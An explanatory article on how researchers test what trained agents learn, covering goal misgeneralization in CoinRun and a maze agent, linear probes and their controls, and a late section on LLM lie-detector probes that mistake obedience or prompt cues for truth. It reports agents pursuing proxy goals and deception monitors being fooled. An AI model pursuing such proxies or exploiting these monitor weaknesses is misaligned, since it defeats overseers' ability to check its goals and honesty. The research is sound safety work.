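# Checking what a trained agent has learned: probes of its internal representations and invariance tests of its policy

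## How an agent can succeed in training and learn the wrong thing

Probes and invariance tests are two families of methods for finding out what a trained AI agent has learned. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen fact about the agent's situation, such as where an object is, from the numbers inside the agent's neural network. An invariance test changes the agent's input in a way that should, or should not, affect its behaviour, then checks whether it does. Researchers use both because an agent can earn a high training score by relying on something that happened to accompany the goal its designers intended.

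### Reinforcement learning and policy networks

Agents of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If γ is a number slightly below 1, the return is

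G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so the same reward is worth more when it arrives sooner. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to probabilities over its actions, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, shows the search in its simplest form. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how it runs some episodes, then adjusts the policy to make actions from high-return episodes more probable and actions from low-return episodes less probable. Later algorithms refine this step but keep the same basic approach. The designers' intentions enter the calculation only through the reward.

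In modern systems the policy is a neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one that solves mazes. The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel colour image as input and outputs probabilities over five actions (up, down, left, right and stay put). It has 15 convolutional layers, a standard design for images, and 3.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, change with every image. A single layer about halfway through the network produces 32,768 activations. These may contain a trace of a feature, meaning a property of the situation that the network could represent or respond to, such as where the cheese is, where the walls are, or how far the mouse is from the corner.

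### The cheese and the corner

The running example is that maze. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Software generates a new layout for each level, so the mouse cannot rely on a memorised route. In training, though, the cheese is always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right part of the maze.

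If the cheese is always exactly in the corner, the goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" call for the same moves in every training level. More training on such levels cannot separate them, because both earn the same return. If the cheese can be anywhere in the five-by-five block, the goals differ slightly, since a mouse that ran to the corner and stopped would sometimes miss the cheese by a few squares. But a policy that heads for the top right and responds to the cheese only once it is close still loses almost no return.

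"Go to the top right" is a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere, such as when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner. A difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later is called a distribution shift. Some shift is almost unavoidable, since no training set covers everything an agent will meet. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the more general point that when a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different one in new situations.

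### The wrong goal or a lost skill

Agents fail under distribution shift for many reasons. An agent can lose skill, as when a mouse bumps into walls because the new mazes have an unfamiliar colour. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. For example, the mouse might navigate a new maze without a wrong turn but go to a corner with no cheese in it.

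*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) introduces a formal test for goal misgeneralization. The test compares how probable an agent's path in a new environment is under two kinds of explanation. In the first, the agent was pursuing a goal, and the probability is averaged over all the goals it might have had. In the second, the agent was following a fixed rule that ties each immediate observation to an action, and the probability is averaged over all such rules. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earned little reward and its path is more probable under the goal-based explanation. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test sorted hand-scripted paths correctly. Paths that ran straight to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they struck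 a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice researchers judge by inspection whether an agent is still capable.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that is consistent with some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. To be consistent with another goal, the behaviour only needs to be something an observer can view as performing that other task well. The model does not have to represent a goal internally or want to reach it.

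One of their agents shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner smoothly across difficult terrain and accumulated penalties, even though its observations included them. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which would have scored about zero. The agent's skill made the outcome worse, and more skill might not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument about agents that plan ahead, saying that an agent with a better model of the world but a wrong estimate of what is valuable will make better plans for pursuing the wrong goal.

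Language models can fail in the same way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model. Training on questions under one label raised its accuracy from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the identical questions under another label fell to zero.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The best known used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin, which earns 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random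 reachable place.

The agent ran to the end of the level as capably as before and generally ignored the coin. In the published paper, Langosco and colleagues took this to demonstrate that it had learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin"; in another version, they wrote that the behaviour "suggests" this. "Suggests" fits this first result better, because an agent that had learned another proxy, such as heading for the end wall, would have behaved the same way. To separate these two explanations, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

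Alongside the policy, the training method fits a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic therefore learned different proxies, even though they were trained in the same run on the same reward and share most of their network.

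An agent that ignores the coin will still often collect it, because the coin often lies on its path, so the raw success rate needs a baseline for comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude baseline that only moved or jumped rightwards got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the 3.63-point difference, and they show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues had also included a baseline, the rate at which a policy blind to the coin would hit it by accident. Even their agents with no exposure to moved coins did a little better than that baseline, so these agents may not be totally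 indifferent to the coin, despite a strong tendency to ignore it.

### A few telling levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent's behaviour on the test levels improved greatly, and larger shares helped more. However, 2% will not necessarily be enough in other environments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy can fail to stop an agent from learning the proxy. In the paper, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Suppose that a share α of the training levels does distinguish the two goals, and that scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that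 follows the proxy everywhere is still optimal on all the other levels, and it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some distance ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.01.

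The theorem establishes a possibility but does not predict which policy a given network will learn. To investigate that, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments, including one in a version of the maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Under ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese was usually on a dish, and the dish was the proxy, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The difference presumably comes from how readily each network picks up each cue, which nobody could have inferred from the reward.

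Shah and colleagues found a related case in a game with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so it had learned to gather shields as a proxy despite evidence against doing so. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

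A designer who correctly guesses which proxy an agent might learn can add levels that expose it. If nobody has thought of the proxy, or if the situations that would reveal it are too rare or too expensive to create in large numbers, someone has to examine the trained agent.

### Three questions about a trained agent

"What has the agent learned?" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers for the same agent.

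When the mouse walks past the cheese, its behaviour alone does not show whether its activations contain the cheese's position. The CoinRun agent and the maze agent can both ignore the object that once brought reward, but their networks seem to differ in whether they represent it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the raw image, the second policy asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's late-layer activations, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This evidence is indirect, because the second policy may have failed to use information that was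 in the activations. In the maze network, by contrast, Mini and colleagues found activations that track the cheese.

A network may encode the cheese's position without using it, or use it only when the cheese is near. The mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese's position if moving the cheese, with all else the same, would change what the mouse does, for example by making it turn left instead of right.

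*What does the agent aim at?* People usually care about this question because an answer would help predict behaviour in untested situations. It is also the least settled of the three. For Shah and colleagues, an agent has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* is concerned with goals that the network represents internally, either as an explicit estimate of reward or as something that plays the same role implicitly. A mouse that ends up in the top-right corner might represent the corner as a destination, or it might only have a habit of going up and right wherever the walls allow. The two kinds of mice would behave differently in a maze where the only route to the corner first leads down and to the left. Trained agents can at least be systematic about what they pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement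 Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their maze agents had largely coherent preferences between objects they had never encountered together in training.

A probe tests what information the network carries. In the maze, a researcher would freeze the network, record its activations on many levels, and train a small model to predict the cheese's position from them. If the predictions are good on new levels, the position can be worked out from the activations, whether or not the policy uses it. An invariance test checks what the behaviour depends on. The researcher would recolour the walls, which should not change the mouse's route, or move the cheese, which should, and compare the action probabilities or the routes before and after. This test needs no access to the network's interior, but it covers only the changes that somebody thought to make. Neither method directly measures what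 the agent aims at, which has to be inferred from both kinds of evidence.

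## How a probe is trained on an agent's activations and what its accuracy shows

The score of a probe for the cheese reflects more than what the maze network has learned. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's use in language research, Belinkov (2021) stresses that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

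### Choosing the feature and the levels

A researcher has to choose the feature in advance, so a probe cannot reveal a proxy that nobody suspected. The probe learns to predict labels, the true values of that feature, which are easy to obtain when the agent's world is a simulation because the program already stores them. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated code for 22 Atari games to work out what the console's 128 bytes of memory held, which gave them labels for 308 variables, such as the position of the ball in Pong. For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a label that can be computed from timing alone, the share of the episode remaining, which falls from 1 at the start to about 0 at success.

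The exact choice of feature matters because a network may carry the cheese's row and column, the quadrant of the maze that contains it, or its direction from the mouse in an easily readable form, but not the other two. Suppose the researcher picks the quadrant.

The mazes used to train the agent are unsuitable for training this probe. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, every label is the same, and a probe can score perfectly by ignoring the activations and always answering "top right". Varying the cheese's position within the five-by-five block hardly helps. Even if the probe had to name the exact square, guessing the middle of the block would never be wrong by more than two squares in either direction. Mazes come in different sizes, so the block's place in the image changes from level to level, but a probe could find the corner from the outer walls without using the cheese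 at all. A high score would then show only that the activations encode where the corner is. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in progressively larger regions of the corner, the agents also kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

The probe's data must come from levels in which the feature varies independently of its proxy. In the maze example, the cheese must appear in each quadrant equally often, in mazes of every size. To check this, the researcher can try to predict the quadrant from only the maze's size and the corner's position. These predictions should be no more accurate than chance. The next section covers subtler correlations that can remain. The network is still the one trained on corner mazes, so the new levels are a distribution shift for it. The probe therefore measures what the network computes in the new levels,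 which may differ from what it computes in the old ones.

The experimenter also has to choose which policy acts while the activations are recorded. A mouse that always heads for the corner produces few frames from the rest of the maze. Anand and colleagues collected one set of frames from an agent acting at random and another from a trained agent that took a random action with probability 0.2 at each step. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives a reason for using both kinds of data. Its agents control a simple machine that reads symbols and whose internal state they never see. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent picks about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the final count is even. If an agent keeps such a machine in a few states most of the time, a probe can score well on the agent's own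 play by guessing those states, even if the network tracks the state poorly.

### Recording activations and fitting the probe

The researcher now freezes the network's parameters so that the experiment can't change them, and picks a layer. The layer halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, and the simplest approach is to join all 32,768 activations into one vector, h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends reporting how the score changes from layer to layer, not only the best layer's score.

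In a language model, the researcher must also choose the position in the text at which to read the activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to test whether models have memorised benchmark questions, and it reads the activations before the answer appears. Activations computed after the answer also reflect how well the model can answer, so a probe could detect that competence instead of memorisation. Timing also matters for an agent with a memory. Once the agent has taken ten steps towards the cheese, a probe could infer roughly where the cheese is from the remembered route alone.

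Next, the researcher splits the data into training and test sets by whole episodes. Successive frames of an episode are almost identical, and the cheese and walls don't move. If frames from one maze were in both sets, a probe could score well by memorising which label goes with that maze's walls, without learning to locate cheese in general. Allchin uses 70% of episodes for training and 30% for testing. Anand and colleagues also made sure that no frame appeared in both sets, which is sensible in games that always open the same way.

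The standard probe is logistic regression. For each class k (here, each quadrant) it has a vector of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it turns the activations into probabilities:

P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

where yᵢ is the true label of example i and N is the number of examples. The first term is large when the probe gives the true quadrant a low probability. The second penalises large weights, which matters here because four quadrants and 32,768 activations require 131,072 weights, probably more than the number of mazes. The researcher sets λ using some of the training episodes, held back for the purpose.

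For a numerical feature, linear regression replaces logistic regression. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits a separate probe for each coordinate of a simulated system and reports the average error in degrees or centimetres. For angles, it predicts the cosine and sine separately, which avoids treating 359° and 1° as far apart.

Finally, the researcher scores the probe on the held-out episodes. Accuracy is a fair measure if the classes are about equally common, as the quadrants are by design. Otherwise it can mislead badly. Suppose an agent carries a key in 5% of frames. A probe that always answers "no key" is 95% accurate and has found nothing. The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of the probe's "key" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "key" frames that it finds:

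F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The probe that always predicts "no key" gets an F1 of 0.97 for that class and 0 for "key", so its macro F1 is 0.49.

### Why a stronger probe can say less

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of activations, so it succeeds if moving the cheese to another quadrant reliably shifts one of those sums. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers. It can also respond to combinations of activations, such as one being high while another is low, so it can find features that a linear probe misses.

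However, the more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success reveals about the network. Let Y be the cheese's position, X the image, and H₁, H₂ and so on the activations of successive layers. Each layer computes its activations only from those before it, so a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies:

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; H₁) ≥ I(Y; H₂) ≥ …

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The network can lose information about the cheese or change its form, but it cannot add any. (For an agent with memory, X is the whole history of what it has observed.) A probe with unlimited capacity and data could therefore recover from the raw image anything it could recover from a later layer. If a layer keeps the whole image in scrambled form, such a probe could also recover from that layer anything computable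 from the image, even if the network were untrained.

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) compares the problem of overly powerful probes to what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify a face from activity in the retina, but that does not mean that the retina recognises faces, because the decoder does the recognising.

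Many neuroscientists use linear probes for this reason, as a stand-in for what the next stage of processing could easily read. Ivanova and colleagues consider this reasonable but imperfect, because the layers of artificial networks are mostly non-linear and may use information that a linear probe cannot extract. Belinkov also reports an opposing argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That is correct, but the cheese is visible in the image, so we already know the information enters the network. It is more useful to test whether the network has put that information in a more accessible form. One way to measure this is minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits added by the probe's complexity.

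### What each control rules out

The cheapest comparison is with a rule that always gives the most common label. It shows how much of the score label frequencies could explain. Allchin builds it into the score:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

A recovery of 0 means the probe is only as accurate as the majority rule, and a recovery of 1 means it is perfect. If the most common answer changes during an episode, the rule should change with it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a baseline that accounts for position in the sequence. On a bracket-matching task, this baseline is right 24% of the time, while the real probes reach 100%.

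A second probe of the same kind, trained on the raw observation, tests whether the network has made the feature easier to read. In the maze, its inputs are the image's 12,288 colour values. The equivalent for a language model is a classifier that uses only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds one from the frequencies of strings of three to five characters. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe on the activations, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond surface wording.

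Probing an untrained network with the same architecture but random parameters shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture alone. Random layers scramble an image but can preserve much of its information, and convolutional layers also preserve information about where things are. Anand and colleagues probed agents that had trained for 50 million frames on each of the 22 games. The agents' average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for untrained networks and 0.11 for the majority rule. The trained agent beat the untrained network in only one game, Tennis. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the gap may partly reflect that some agents had learned little. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scored no points, its F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the untrained network. But the gap also appears in games that the agents played well. Training for reward does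 not encourage a network to preserve details that do not affect its actions, so it may discard them.

Control tasks with random labels are aimed at the probe's own capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed, so that a given word had the same arbitrary tag in every sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with this task. A probe can do it only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is

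selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the MLP could have scored nearly as well by memorising arbitrary tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a probe by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

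The method needs something that recurs, as words do, for the probe to memorise. Belinkov notes that it is less clear what to use for features of whole sentences, and agents raise the same difficulty. One option in the maze is to assign a fixed random quadrant to every square where the mouse might stand. Another comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to separate successful from failed states at various positions in a language model's reasoning. Such a probe could do well by recognising the position and predicting its usual success rate. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves that rate unchanged. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks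 a random positive case above a random negative one.

Shuffling all the labels is a much weaker test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes that reached 69% to 91% accuracy on a three-way task fell to an average of 33% with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance. But even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score at chance on new examples, because no rule connects them to the shuffled labels. Shuffling can reveal a mistake in the scoring, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

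Selectivity can also understate what a model has learned. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for two features of sentence structure had negative selectivity throughout training. The control labels depended only on the identity of each word, which was easier to read from the activations than sentence structure. Selectivity on both features still rose steadily as the model trained, so the negative values did not mean that it had learned nothing about them.

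The control also exposed six false positives in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of six language models. Nadaf used a two-layer MLP to predict the answers to 12 simple tasks from the models' activations, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. On the task of naming an object's colour, the probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but an identical probe trained on shuffled pairings of objects and colours scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are few common colour words, so ten guesses will usually include the right one whatever the object is. None of the six results reached the minimum selectivity of 0.05 that Nadaf required.

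### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a linear probe that predicts which quadrant of the maze contains the cheese. The probe is tested on 1,000 new mazes, with the cheese in each quadrant equally often.

| What makes the prediction (invented figures) | Accuracy | Lead of the real probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 92% | – |
| Probe on raw pixels | 88% | 4 points |
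| Probe on an untrained network | 85% | 7 points |
| Probe trained on random labels | 30% | 62 points |
| Most common quadrant | 25% | 67 points |

Selectivity is 62 points, so the probe is not succeeding by memorising arbitrary labels. Reporting only this control could make the result look more impressive than it is, because a linear probe locates the cheese nearly as accurately from the pixels, and a probe on an untrained network reaches 85% accuracy. Training therefore added at most seven points. A seven-point gain cuts the error rate from 15% to 8%, which may be worth explaining, but most of the 92% accuracy is not evidence of what the agent learned.

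The four-point lead over raw pixels could also be noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compare probes using McNemar's test, which looks only at examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first probe alone is right on b examples and the second alone on c, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the network probe alone is right on 70 mazes and the pixel probe alone on 30. The statistic is 40² / 100 = 16, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 test mazes and the same proportions, it would be only 1.6. The test assumes independent examples, so the researcher should count mazes, not frames. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits.

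A sensible next step would be to probe for a harder feature, such as the exact square. The baselines' accuracy would probably fall, leaving more room to detect a difference.

A probe can recover information that a model doesn't use, so even a large lead over every baseline would not show that the mouse uses the cheese's position. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that researchers had added at random to half of a model's inputs. To test whether an agent uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the agent's behaviour, as later experiments did with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

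### When a probe finds nothing

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that "the property is not encoded". The feature may be present in a non-linear form, in another layer or at another position, the probe may have had too little data, or the network may encode a closely related feature instead. The Atari agent that played Pong won by the maximum of 21 points, yet probes for the positions of the ball and paddles and for the score averaged an F1 of 0.09, about the same as for an untrained network. The agent probably could not have played that well without responding to the ball, but its activations may have encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle instead. The scoring was also strict, since each probe had to pick the exact value out of 256.

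A probe's failure is more informative if the researcher can show that the network could have represented the feature. In Allchin's experiments on the even-or-odd task, agents trained with a weak reinforcement-learning algorithm did no better than random play, and a linear probe for the state beat the majority rule by only 0.01. With a stronger algorithm, the agents earned more reward and the probe's lead rose to between 0.13 and 0.20, still well below the 0.46 that full knowledge of the state would allow. The network's capacity was not the obstacle, because the same type of network learned to predict the machines' hidden states perfectly when trained on them directly. Allchin still claims only that the state was not linearly recoverable from the features the policy used.

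Nadaf's study shows that researchers can sometimes steer a language model to do a task even when they fail to decode the right answer from its activations. The study used function vectors, which researchers make by averaging a model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activations on a new prompt can make the model do the task without any examples in the prompt. Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations at earlier layers to see which answer it produces. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer. The logit lens revealed the right answer but steering failed in only three.

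In five of the ten cases, the answer was present in a form that the logit lens could not read. When the task was to give the first letter of a word, for example, the logit lens found the answer in one model 8% of the time, while the MLP probe found it 91% of the time, compared with 35% for its control. No decoder that Nadaf tried could read the answer in the other five cases, although steering reached accuracies between 0.46 and 0.90. Three of those five involve the colour task, where the control scores 0.88 or more. A probe can barely outscore a control that high even if the signal is real, so these three cases are better described as untestable by this method than as undecodable.

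The function vectors worked best when Nadaf added them at early layers, but the answers became readable only about 20 layers later, if at all. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. A probe for the answer alone would miss an activation pattern that already determined what the model would do. Similarly, a probe for the cheese's position could fail at a late layer of the maze network if that layer retained only which way to turn next.

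## Probes that track a correlated feature instead of the intended one

A probe is also a trained model, so it can learn a shortcut just as the mouse can. Suppose a researcher places the cheese in all four quadrants equally often, but records the maze network's activations while a skilled player steers the mouse to the cheese. Late in each episode the mouse is close to the cheese, so a probe for the cheese's location can score well by reading the mouse's position instead. The mouse's position is a confounder, a feature correlated with the one under test. Testing on new mazes won't expose the mistake if the same player controls the mouse. High selectivity won't rule it out either, because the probe isn't memorising arbitrary labels. The researcher has to test the probe on frames where the mouse is far from the cheese.

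### Why training favours some shortcuts

The logistic probe described earlier is trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours features that vary a lot. Suppose the intended feature moves the activations by 1 in either direction and a confounder moves them by 5. The confounder can then produce the same change in the probe's output with a weight one-fifth as large. Since the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, it is 25 times smaller for the confounder. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar bias arises without any penalty when a probe is trained by gradient descent on classes it can separate perfectly.

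One simulation used 1,000 training examples, each with the intended feature, a confounder and many coordinates of pure noise. The confounder agreed with the label about 90% of the time. With enough noise coordinates, the probe classified most examples by the confounder and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It then did badly on new data in which the confounder agreed with the label only half the time.

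Their remedy is whitening, which transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. This restored almost perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still helped a great deal when there were more. The researcher can use whitening without knowing what the confounder is, but it removes only the advantage that the confounder gets from its larger scale. If the confounder matches the label in every training example, the probe still cannot distinguish it from the intended feature.

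### Lie detectors and role-play

Some of the clearest evidence of confounding comes from probes meant to detect lies by language models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier truth and deception probes on models playing characters who deny established facts. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since what a role-playing model believes is disputed.

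They used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek* and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. A short system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, set up each persona without telling the model how to answer particular questions. The astronomer, for instance, had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once truthfully as an assistant and once falsely as a persona. The first author checked the resulting 8,916 answers by hand.

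In this first version of the data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. A probe that detected only the prompt would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt, by inserting the assistant's true answer as if the model had given it while playing the persona. A probe can't use the prompt to tell which answer is true in this version.

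Three further datasets set truth against a suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and almost all the earlier answers are wrong. Another wrong answer is then more probable than a right one. In the original persona data, the true answer was the more probable of the two in about 83% of pairs.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts the character's belief without breaking an instruction.
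- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, for example. The false answer to 7 + 6 has square brackets and the true one has round brackets. Other examples reverse the two kinds of bracket, so their shape does not give the answer away.

The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones. The table includes nine earlier probes because von Klinski and colleagues also adapted one of the original eight to a chat format.

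| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, using the main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
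| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
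| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier probes look useful when the two answers follow different prompts, with scores between 0.862 and 0.941. When both answers follow the same persona prompt, two of those six fall below chance, including the "Did you lie?" probe, which drops from 0.901 to 0.328. Inserting answers the model would not have given does not by itself explain the drop, because the same probe scores 0.991 when both answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt.

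The compliance test is the hardest. Eight of the nine probes score below 0.5, and seven score below 0.2. A score of 0.032 means that the probe ranked a false, obedient answer above a true, disobedient one about 97% of the time, so on these questions it detected obedience very reliably. The one probe that passed this test ranked answers completely backwards on persona belief, so its pass is weak evidence that it tracks truth.

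Of the six probes that did well at first, two barely changed under the same persona prompt. Both were trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, so they could not have used the prompt as a shortcut. This was not always enough, since one of the two, the chat-format probe, scored only 0.215 in the same test on Gemma 4.

### Training a probe against its shortcuts

The new probe in the table is still a logistic regression. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on negated versions of many of them. They also added questions where the system prompt forces the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says to always answer "No", and the question asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled true although it disobeys the prompt. The models assigned the false, obedient reply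 more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get these labels wrong.

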